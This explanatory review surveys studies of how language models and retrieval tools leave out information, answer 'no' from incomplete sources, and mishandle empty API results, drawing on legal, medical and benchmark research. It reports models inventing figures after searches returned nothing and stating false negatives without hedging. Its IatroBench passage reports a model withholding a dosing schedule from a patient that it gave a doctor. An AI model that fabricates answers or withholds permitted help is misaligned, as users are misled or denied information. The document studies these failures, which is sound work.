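People who know the documents well can notice what an answer leaves out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists questioned a retrieval system about papers they had written. All ten noticed incomplete answers without prompting, and eight noticed that an answer had missed a paper's main point. Made-up citation details were harder for them to spot. Only one scientist noticed these unprompted, although several more found them when they worked through a checklist.

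The scientists had written the sources, which made them unusual readers. They worried that people who had not read a paper closely would not know when the system had ignored an important section. In an earlier phase of the study, the system explained how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using them. It named all four measurements correctly but left out the calibration settings and test conditions. The experts said the description would mislead readers without these details. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that is weak by current standards, so the study is better evidence about how readers find errors than about how often current models make them.

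### When the retrieved text is not enough

If the search fails, a model that keeps strictly to its documents should abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this in *Sufficient Context*. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille last weekend, it becomes sufficient. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a language model can judge whether a text is sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

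The researchers then sorted about 1,450 questions from three standard collections by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them. The text was insufficient for 55% of the questions in one collection, which requires combining facts from several passages. Retrieval improved the models' accuracy overall but also made them abstain less often.

| Model | Abstentions without retrieval | Abstentions with retrieval |
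|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

The models abstained less, but when the text was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Their typical failure in this test was a false answer rather than an omission. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text on the subject may make a model more confident. By contrast, when MYCIN lacked a fact, it skipped the rule that needed it and concluded less.

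A developer who blocked every answer for which the retrieved text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models were right on 35–62% of those questions. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the rest came from the model's training. One question was about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in a television series. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role had to come from training.

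Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and had the system abstain below a threshold. This raised accuracy on the questions the system did answer by 2–10%. They also trained open models on examples in which the correct response was "I don't know", but those models still gave more wrong answers than abstentions. A better retriever would not have removed all the errors, since the models sometimes answered wrongly even when the retrieved text was sufficient.

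The sufficiency test can miss omissions when the answer is a list. If a timetable shows only the 8:00 flight to Chicago and omits an evening flight, it still supports a plausible answer to the question of which flights leave on Monday. A rater who saw only that timetable would probably call it sufficient and not notice the omission. The study's models also date from 2024, and some later models abstain far more readily.

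### Legal research tools

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Publishers of legal databases were soon selling AI tools that they said would prevent this by answering from retrieved documents. The preprint of a study by Magesh and colleagues collects some of their claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and answers "grounded in the closed universe of authoritative content". Casetext said its product was designed to answer only from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the database Westlaw, claimed retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

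Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They registered the questions publicly before the test to show that they hadn't picked ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, some concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, some asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false assumption.

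| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but the vendors had plainly exaggerated and could defend some of their claims only by defining hallucination narrowly. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or cites a source that does not support it. The tools' citations usually linked to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided.

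The tools also misstated cases they had retrieved. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or attributed one side's argument to the court. In other answers, the tools relied on rulings that later courts had overturned.

In one of the errors, an omission produced a false statement. Lexis+ AI told its user that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited a 2023 case. The case describes this law, but the answer did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that same case. A program that checked the statement against the passage describing the law would have found support for it.

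Magesh and colleagues call an answer incomplete if the tool refuses to answer, gives irrelevant information, or makes correct claims without citing any authority. A refusal is an abstention, not a silent omission, and they count a true answer that covers only part of the question as correct. The study therefore has no figure for silent omissions, and some of the 65% of accurate answers from Lexis+ AI may contain them.

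Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of questions because it searches only articles about legal practice by the company's own lawyers, not the cases and statutes themselves. Many answers were therefore missing at the first of the four steps, before any search began. The narrow collection did not make the remaining answers reliable. Among complete answers, nearly half contained a hallucination, about the same share as for Westlaw's tool, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. The tool failed to answer more often than the others, but was not more accurate when it did answer.

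Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which partly explains its high rate. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 20 has a 33% chance. Shorter answers would have lowered the rate, and this study would not have penalized them for being shorter.

These results date from 2024, when the researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April and Westlaw's tool in late May. LexisNexis released a second version soon after its tool was tested. In its response to the study, LexisNexis (2024) pointed out that its tool had done better than its competitors' in several areas and repeated its promise of hallucination-free linked citations. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal website LLRX, advises readers to treat the study with caution because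 the products have changed. The study's error rates should not be taken as estimates for today's tools, but its evidence that a real citation can accompany a false claim does not depend on the version tested.

### Two medical studies with opposite results

Two studies of medical questions measured omissions, and they seem to disagree about retrieval. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval, on 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of statements that a good answer must contain, 1,925 in all. Eighteen medical experts traced these statements through the system, so the study measures how many were lost at each stage.

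Retrieval caused the largest loss of required statements. The retriever fetched 16 passages per question, but only 22% were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages at all. Together, the passages supported only 33% of the required statements. The models lost more by choosing poorly among the retrieved passages. Of about 3.5 relevant passages per question, GPT-4o cited 1.8 on average and Llama cited 1.2, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

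A model that reported only what it had retrieved could therefore have covered at most a third of the required statements. The real models covered far more because they also used what they had learned in training. With retrieval, GPT-4o covered 62% of the statements that no retrieved passage supported, compared with 64% without retrieval.

Even so, both models did slightly worse with retrieval than without it, on every measure.

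| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers containing every required statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Required statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

Most of these changes are small, since 2.5 percentage points is only five of 200 answers, but they are all in the same direction. Retrieval made the answers slightly less accurate and slightly less complete. Fabricated references also persisted. Llama produced 38% of its references itself instead of taking them from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of those.

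Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search by filtering out irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query. On one set of exam questions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets but did not improve on the other three, where it was already strong. The tests measured accuracy, not completeness, but the results suggest that much of the harm came from the particular search method.

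The second study, *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, expanded in 2026), uses 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed. For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions (4,249 across all cases) from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. A system commits an error of omission if it fails to recommend an appropriate action, and an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate one. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out the antibiotic would be an error of omission, and prescribing opioids would be an error of commission.

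Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four commercial clinical tools that search medical literature. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, the same kind of error as MYCIN's advice to treat cholera with tetracycline alone. A system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

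Most of the systems tested were general language models, so the 80% figure doesn't show that retrieval causes omissions. The four clinical tools that used retrieval had the lowest error rates, which counts against the idea that retrieval merely replaces one kind of error with another. Suppose a general model makes a severe error in 20 of 100 cases, with 16 omissions and 4 harmful recommendations. If retrieval only turned one kind of error into the other, the total would stay at 20. Even if it removed all four harmful recommendations without adding any omissions, 16 errors would remain, so a retrieval tool can get below 16 only by making fewer omissions than the general model.

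In the real comparison, unlike in this example, the clinical tools differ from the general models in more than retrieval. Their developers have probably written detailed instructions for giving medical advice. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this when a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools slightly worse. The tools as a group still did better than the four best general models under every prompt. The study therefore shows that a system that uses retrieval can omit less than its rivals, but it doesn't show that retrieval was the reason.

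The share of omissions also depends on how strictly one counts them. The automatic grader often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system may reasonably leave to the doctor. An adequate quick opinion can therefore look badly incomplete when judged as a full consultation. But excluding any one category of action from the scoring left the ranking of the systems broadly unchanged, so the clinical tools' good results do not seem to depend on counselling or follow-up items.

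The two studies are compatible because they compared different things. Kim and colleagues changed only the retrieval to isolate its effect, but they used models from 2024 and a standard search that mostly returned irrelevant passages. Wu and colleagues tested current commercial products in May and June 2026, but could not separate the effect of the search from that of the rest of each product. A reasonable reading is that poor retrieval makes answers both less accurate and less complete, and that a well-built system can avoid both problems.

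In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues also asked 101 physicians to write treatment plans for some of the same cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. Adding all the model's suggestions to their own ideas would have produced plans that scored higher than either their actual plans or the model's advice.

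Models also omit information for reasons unrelated to retrieved documents. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found that Claude Opus gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing a patient's dose of a sedative, but refused to give one to a patient in the same situation. All five models that Gringras could compare withheld more from patients than from doctors. An automatic judge gave a perfect score for completeness to 87% of the answers in which a more detailed evaluation had found a harmful omission.

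### Asking for a complete list

A list is easier to grade than medical advice, because people can disagree about what complete medical advice would contain. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 200 tasks that required filling in a whole table from the web. One task asked for the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows.

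An agent succeeded only if its table had no missing, wrong or extra entries. The best of more than ten systems succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and most were close to zero. People working alone succeeded on only 20%, though several people checking one another's work could get almost everything right. The agents were much better at finding individual entries, and with enough attempts they scored nearly 80% on a measure that balances missing entries against wrong ones.

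The large gap between these figures is partly arithmetic. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each entry right, independently of the others, will complete a 50-entry table without error only 8% of the time. With a 99% chance per entry, it will do so 61% of the time. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how much the agents left out, and a false entry also makes a table fail. Wong and colleagues traced the failures to incomplete plans, failed searches that the agents did not rephrase and retry, and misuse of evidence they had found.

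The agents also have to decide when to stop searching. The software agent that listed a UNIX directory received every file in a single reply and could record that the list was complete. But an agent that has searched the web and found eight countries matching a description cannot tell from the search results whether a ninth exists.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 900 questions, most of which ask for a complete set of answers. One asks for all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Specifying the year and source keeps the correct answer from changing as the web changes.

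They score each answer by its precision P, the share of listed items that are right, and its recall R, the share of right items that it lists. The two combine into a single score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the correct list has ten countries. An agent that stops early and names six of them, with no errors, has 100% precision and 60% recall, for an F1 score of 75%. An agent that names all ten along with ten wrong ones has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 67%. Gupta and colleagues found that some agents stopped too soon, while others padded their lists with doubtful items to avoid missing correct ones. Even the most advanced agents they tested struggled to be both accurate and complete.

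This is the clearest trade-off between falsehood and omission in these studies, but it is between two ways of using the same search tool. An agent can name fewer doubtful items and miss more correct ones, or do the reverse, just as changing a system's threshold for answering exchanges one kind of error for the other. More work can reduce both kinds of error. The accuracy of Google's Gemini Deep Research agent rose steadily as the researchers let it make more attempts at each question.

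Neither test distinguishes silent omissions from acknowledged ones. An agent that names six countries and warns that there may be others gets the same score as one that presents the six as the full list, although the warning can be more useful to a user than a seventh country.

Newer results show that coverage also depends on the software around the model. In a 24-case comparison in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of professional research reports, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had a coverage score of 52%, Perplexity's system 47% and Qwen's 38%. Stronger systems are now available. An open-source research program using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than all three. The same model scored almost 12 percentage points lower in the benchmark's own, simpler research program, so the difference came from how the two programs had it search and write.

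## When language models answer "no" from incomplete documents

Researchers asked a retrieval system how much a company called Green Fields Co. had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The system fetched passages about 2018, but none of them mentioned fundraising. It answered that the company had not raised any funds that month, when it should have said that the documents did not contain enough information to tell.

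*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate a failure to abstain. The model made the closed-world assumption without being told to, treating a few passages as a complete record of the company's finances.

An automatic classifier put only 6 of the system's 832 wrong answers in this category. That figure is a poor guide to how often models make the mistake, because the classifier's error types matched human labels only 40% of the time. The classifier also assigned each error to one stage of the system, so if a failed search led to a false "no", the error could count as a search failure instead. In one such case, the system had to say which of two defendants received the longer sentence. It stated that the context did not mention H. Price's sentence but still answered that G.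 Torres's four years were longer, when Price had received eight. The system had found the passage about Price, but a later ranking step dropped it.

### A master index and a highlights digest

*When Absence Is Evidence* measures this error directly with a test called CROWN-QA, published in August 2026. One question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". In both versions of this example, the model receives the same question and the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" if the titles come from the conference's "master index" and "unknown" if they come from its "highlights digest".

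The main part of the test has 2,500 such pairs, on subjects including student records, grant rules and drug contraindications. A model that always answers "no", or always answers "unknown", gets half the questions right but never both questions in a pair.

*When Absence Is Evidence* tested three fairly small models. Without special instructions, all three made more over-closure errors (answering "no" from an incomplete source) than under-closure errors (answering "unknown" from a complete one).

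| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

Half the sources in the test are complete, and the models' results would look worse if fewer were. At that proportion, about 32% of Haiku's "no" answers are unjustified. If only one source in ten were complete, 100 questions would produce about 9 justified "no" answers and 37 unjustified ones, raising the unjustified share to about 81%. An unjustified "no" can still be true, since a paper missing from the digest may not exist, and CROWN-QA does not measure how often such answers are false.

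The pairs present completeness in four ways. Some state it outright, as in "this is the complete list", some paraphrase that statement, and some only imply it through the kind of source. The rest prominently mention a complete source but don't establish that the facts shown cover the question.

The models did worst when the kind of source was the only clue to whether a list was complete. Under the four main prompts, they answered correctly for 82–100% of the implicitly complete sources but only 0–28% of the implicitly incomplete ones. Among the incomplete sources, they did badly on activity feeds, update bulletins, briefing summaries and highlights digests alike. They treated nearly any list as complete, so their high scores on complete sources are not evidence that they had recognised those sources as complete.

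The models did better with sources that were complete for too narrow a scope, such as an index of main-track papers for a question about all tracks. Without special instructions, Haiku answered "no" to both versions in 13% of these pairs, compared with 68% of the pairs in which the second source was partial. A narrow scope may be easier to spot because the source's label conflicts with the wording of the question.

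### What instructions changed

The researchers then told the models to answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. They also tested this rule with further instructions. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate.

| Instructions | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| The rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
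| The rule, and "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| The rule, then a review of the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| The rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure, the same kind of tradeoff as raising the threshold for answering. Asking the models to look again had no consistent effect. It made Qwen answer "unknown" more often and Gemma answer "no" more often.

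*When Absence Is Evidence* concludes that prompting redistributes errors instead of removing them, but its figures are a little more encouraging. Compared with no instructions, the rule with step-by-step reasoning reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku. For Gemma, it cut over-closure by 51 percentage points and added 4 points of under-closure.

Most of that improvement came when the text stated the source's coverage. In those partial-source pairs, models given the rule and reasoning got both answers right 95–100% of the time, up from 4–45% without instructions. When the models had to infer coverage from the kind of source, they got both right in 6–15% of pairs, compared with 0–12% without instructions.

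To find where the judgment failed, the researchers had the models write down the scope of the question, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence covered the whole question. In 45–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the first mistake was in the description of the evidence. The models had often misjudged the source before applying any rule to it, which helps explain why stating the rule more carefully did so little for the implied cases.

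### Real proceedings and drug labels

A second part of CROWN-QA uses conference proceedings and drug labels. For the proceedings, the model receives the full title lists of two collections, the full list of only one, or a selection of titles from both. If the question covers both collections, only the two full lists justify a "no". The table gives the share of correct answers for the full lists and for the selection.

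| Model | Full lists, no instructions | Selection, no instructions | Full lists, with the rule | Selection, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.0% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Haiku | 62.8% | 20.3% | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemma | 97.0% | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.0% |

With the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, and Gemma answered "no" almost every time. Haiku's results are the most troubling for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with a prompt, because the rule that cut its over-closure from 41% to 13% on the artificial examples raised it from 80% to 97% on selections from real proceedings.

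The models did better on the drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, a single subsection about blood pressure, or the label's "Highlights", which include a notice that they do not contain all the information needed to use the drug. Without instructions, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for only 19% of the Highlights. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, every model was right at least 85% of the time on all three versions. With the same prompt, Gemma was right on only 3% of the selections from proceedings. The labels' numbered headings and explicit notice apparently gave the models more to reason from than a bare list of titles did.

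### One case under three rules

In ClosureBench, Belardinelli and colleagues state in each prompt how the model should treat missing facts, so it doesn't have to guess whether a source is complete. In the deployment example, Service F has passed its tests but also needs approval, and the prompt contains nothing about approval. The model has to decide whether "Service F may deploy" is true, false or unknown. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, it is "false" only if the prompt lists permission to deploy among the kinds of fact it covers completely.

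Each of the 320 cases appears under all three rules, for a total of 960 questions. The facts alone determine the answer in 128 cases, and the answer depends on the rule in the other 192.

Overall accuracy is misleading with this design because a program can ignore the stated rule and still score 70%. If it always treats missing facts as unknown, it correctly answers all 384 questions from the settled cases and half of the other 576, but it gets none of the 192 changing cases right under all three rules.

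| Model | All questions | Changing cases right under all three rules | Local rule, "false" required | Local rule, "unknown" required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% | 52% |

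Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models never treated a missing fact as false when the prompt left that kind of fact open. But they missed 38–50% of the cases in which the local rule required "false", often answering "unknown" even though the prompt declared the relevant facts complete. This error, called under-closure, is the less common one in CROWN-QA's artificial examples. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made both kinds of error.

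Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, nearly solved the test, while newer models did not. The questions were therefore probably clear and the expected answers correct, and the other models' errors do not reflect a limit of language models in general. However, Belardinelli and colleagues generated the cases from templates, so the scores measure how well a model follows a stated rule in stylised text and may not carry over to ordinary documents.

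### Agents that ask when they should refuse

Belardinelli and colleagues also turned the cases into three tasks for AI agents. In the first, the agent must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a missing fact should have led to a denial, Mistral Medium and the DeepSeek models asked for information 21–23% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout 46% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick never did. An unnecessary question is safer than a wrong denial, but it can waste time when the record of approvals is complete and there is nothing more to look up.

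The second task gives the agent two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial. Here DeepSeek V4 Flash mainly made the opposite error from the one it made in the first task. It treated absence from the partial source as proof of "false" in 30% of the relevant cases, and failed to draw that conclusion from the complete source in only 5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro never made the first error and made the second in 14% of cases. A model that generally tends to answer "unknown" can therefore still treat missing facts as false when it has to keep track of which source is complete.

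In the third task, the list of complete facts changes during a conversation. At first the list is empty, so the answer is "unknown". Then it covers everything, and the answer becomes "false". Finally a shorter list replaces the full one. In half of the 100 conversations the shorter list still covers the question, so the answer should stay "false". Nearly all the models changed their answers when they should have. But when the shorter list still covered the question, Mistral Medium wrongly went back to "unknown" 33% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 97% of the time, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Scout seem to have reacted to the list getting shorter, regardless of what remained on it.

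### Whether stating completeness reverses the error

Average results on the two benchmarks suggest that models answer "no" too readily when they have to infer from ordinary text whether the information is complete, and "unknown" too readily when a formal rule specifies that it is. Several results within the studies do not fit this pattern.

Some sources in CROWN-QA state their coverage outright, and Gemma still over-closed on them. When given the rule, it got both answers right in about half of those pairs. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised this to 99%, with almost all of the gain coming from the incomplete versions. So without reasoning, Gemma answered "no" for about half of the incomplete versions, even though the text made clear that the source was incomplete. Qwen was an exception and made the opposite error. On the real proceedings, where it had to judge coverage from the content,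 it wrongly answered "unknown" for 65% of the complete lists when it had no instructions. In ClosureBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash over-closed in the task with two sources, although the prompt declared which facts were complete.

The studies also differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. They have no models in common. CROWN-QA offers two answer choices and describes sources in plain English, while ClosureBench offers three and uses formal notation. To test the pattern properly, researchers would have to give the same models the same cases twice, once with a formal declaration that the source is complete and once with a source whose name only implies it.

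### What larger models do with silence

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, but a study of hospital records provides some evidence about a larger model. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano read 1,500 discharge summaries and fill in 17 items about each patient. The models were to enter "yes" if the note recorded the item, "no" if it explicitly ruled it out, and "not documented" if it did not mention it. Each model did this three times, with three differently worded prompts that asked for the same thing.

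Murin used Cohen's kappa to measure how well answers agreed across prompts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two models had almost the same median, 0.69 and 0.68. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". So the answers mostly agreed on whether a finding was present, but differed on whether the note ruled it out or did not mention it. The larger model was no more consistent about this distinction overall. The study had no correct answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.4 infers "no" from a note's silence too often or too rarely. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models.

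Over-closure can also distort measurements of fabrication. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a fact-checking program that compares claims with evidence and labels them supported, refuted or insufficiently covered. Its prompt includes a strict rule, with three worked examples, that silence in the evidence never counts as refutation. According to the paper, a simple judge without this rule confuses the two and overstates the rate of false claims.

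### Noticing that text is missing

A model might be less likely to trust an incomplete document if it could tell that something was missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easy version of this skill. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. For example, if the original sequence begins 117, 121, 125 and the copy begins 117, 125, the missing number is 121.

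A simple program can solve this task by comparing the two texts line by line, but the models often failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the best average F1 score, 71.2%. This score falls when a model misses omitted lines or names lines that were not omitted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% with extended reasoning and 66.9% without. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. The task was also harder when there were fewer omissions.

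The three models tested found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter*, the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to others. Attention can pick out an inserted line but not a deleted one, because a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where the gap is, which is a large part of the answer.

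Llama 4 Maverick scored 40% on this test but over 99% on ClosureBench, so finding a gap and following a stated rule about gaps are evidently separate skills. CROWN-QA requires a third skill, judging completeness from the description of the source, because the model has no original to compare with.

Few later scores are available to show how far models have improved. In June 2026, the top models on the leaderboard of AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page were still ones from the original study. A newer model that can run code could solve the task with a comparison program, so a high score might show only that it used one. Fu and colleagues warned that solving their test would not prove that a model handles omissions well, because the test covers only deleted text and not, for example, a missing step in an argument.

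*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models find wrong items and missing items in lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times as good at finding wrong items as at finding missing ones. The gap looked much smaller for a frontier model, which detected 94% of the wrong items and 64% of the omissions on one set of lists, and 86% and 57% on another.

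These figures overstate the frontier model's ability to find omissions, because it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists in the first set and 84% of those in the second. Its suggestions were therefore weak evidence that a list lacked anything. After adjustment for these false alarms, the model still showed a clear ability to detect wrong items in both sets, but no clear ability to detect missing items in either.

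Models that check other models' work have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, a panel that reviewed possible errors upheld 32% of the reported wrong doses and 25% of the reported fabrications, but only 6% of the reported omissions. A judge can quote a wrong dose but has no text to quote for an omission. Markers like those in AbsenceBench don't solve this problem, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

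The researchers ran an automatic search for a better judging prompt, and in the winning prompt, the judge had to list items and check for each one. Models are much better at checking for particular things than at an open-ended search for gaps. However, this method can find an omission only if a person or the model has listed the missing item.

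## When a tool call returns nothing or only part of the data

Failing to find a flight in a complete timetable justifies answering "no" only if the search used the right term. If the timetable lists airports by code, a program that searches it for "Chicago" finds nothing, although every flight to Chicago O'Hare is there under "ORD". An AI agent that ran this search through a tool call would receive only an empty result, and could not tell from it whether there were no flights to Chicago or the software had not recognised the search term. ClosureBench's agent tasks avoid this ambiguity by giving the model the facts directly.

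*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied how commercial services produce such replies and what agents do with them. An agent reaches these services through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests that programs can send. One API in the study searches for people by job level and company size. The table shows four queries that differ only in how the caller wrote these two conditions.

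| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The API uses the code `vp`, so the equally reasonable `vice_president` returned nothing. It also expects a comma between the two ends of a range. When the caller used a hyphen, the API ignored the condition and returned as many people as it did with no limit on company size. All four replies had a success status code, and none contained an error message.

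An agent that trusted the second reply would tell its user that companies with 51 to 200 employees have no vice presidents. If it trusted the third, it would report more than five times the true number of matches. A careful user might doubt the zero, but the larger number looks normal.

The Boston hospital's thyroid alert failed in a similar way, by looking for amiodarone under an old code. So a "no" can be wrong even when the source is complete. In the earlier formula for how often a "no" is wrong, the coverage r must therefore be multiplied by the chance that the agent's query finds a recorded fact. Suppose a source covers 95% of the true facts, but one query in ten returns nothing because it uses a term that the source does not use. Then r falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If half the candidate facts are true, the share of "no" answers that are wrong rises from 4.8% to about 13%.

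### Rules that software cannot check

Each API has a schema, a machine-readable description of what a request may contain. If the schema lists the values a condition accepts, software can reject any other value before the query runs. The people-search schema required only that the job level be text, so `vice_president` passed.

One reply on its own does not show whether an API applied a condition. Li and colleagues therefore compared the replies to three queries:

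1. a query without the condition,
2. the same query with a valid value for the condition, such as `vp`,
3. the same query with a plausible variant of that value, such as `vice_president`.

If the third reply matches the second, the API handled the variant correctly. If the third reply is empty and the second is not, the API did not recognise the variant. If the third reply matches the first, the API ignored the condition. An error message is also a failure, but it is visible.

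They scored 219 variants on services from 27 vendors and set aside those that the services interpreted correctly. Among the rest, all 111 variants whose schema contained a rule that software could check produced an error. Where the publisher had explained the rule only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 variants failed silently.

Rules that appear only in prose are common. Li and colleagues examined the published descriptions of 2,501 public APIs and found at least one such rule in 40% of them. Of the 721,320 parameters (the separate fields of a request), only 15% had any rule that software could check. Many of the others may not need one, since a field for a person's name, for example, should accept almost any text.

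### What the models told their users

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks that required these services. In one task, the models had to filter people by department. The API accepts at least 18 department names, but its description gives only one example, "executive". The models had to guess the other names, and in all 88 scored attempts they guessed a name the API did not recognise.

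The full test continued until the model answered the user. The researchers ran each query on the real service, returned the result to the model and let it try again, for up to four turns. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with no records. A separate language model classified the final answers.

The model gave the user a false negative in 41% of these 94 runs. Most answers contained some hedge, but in 28% of runs the model gave a false negative without one, and some of one model's answers were just the character "0". In another 12% of runs, the model invented a figure after the search had returned nothing, such as "5 to 7 million" engineers at US companies. The models did not deny that the data existed when queries worked and returned records, so the empty results caused the denials.

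The models tried a different department name in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of these attempts found any records. For example, models looking for people who worked in information security tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the API's name for that department was "it", for information technology. One model removed the department filter, received 42.6 million records, and then tried another name.

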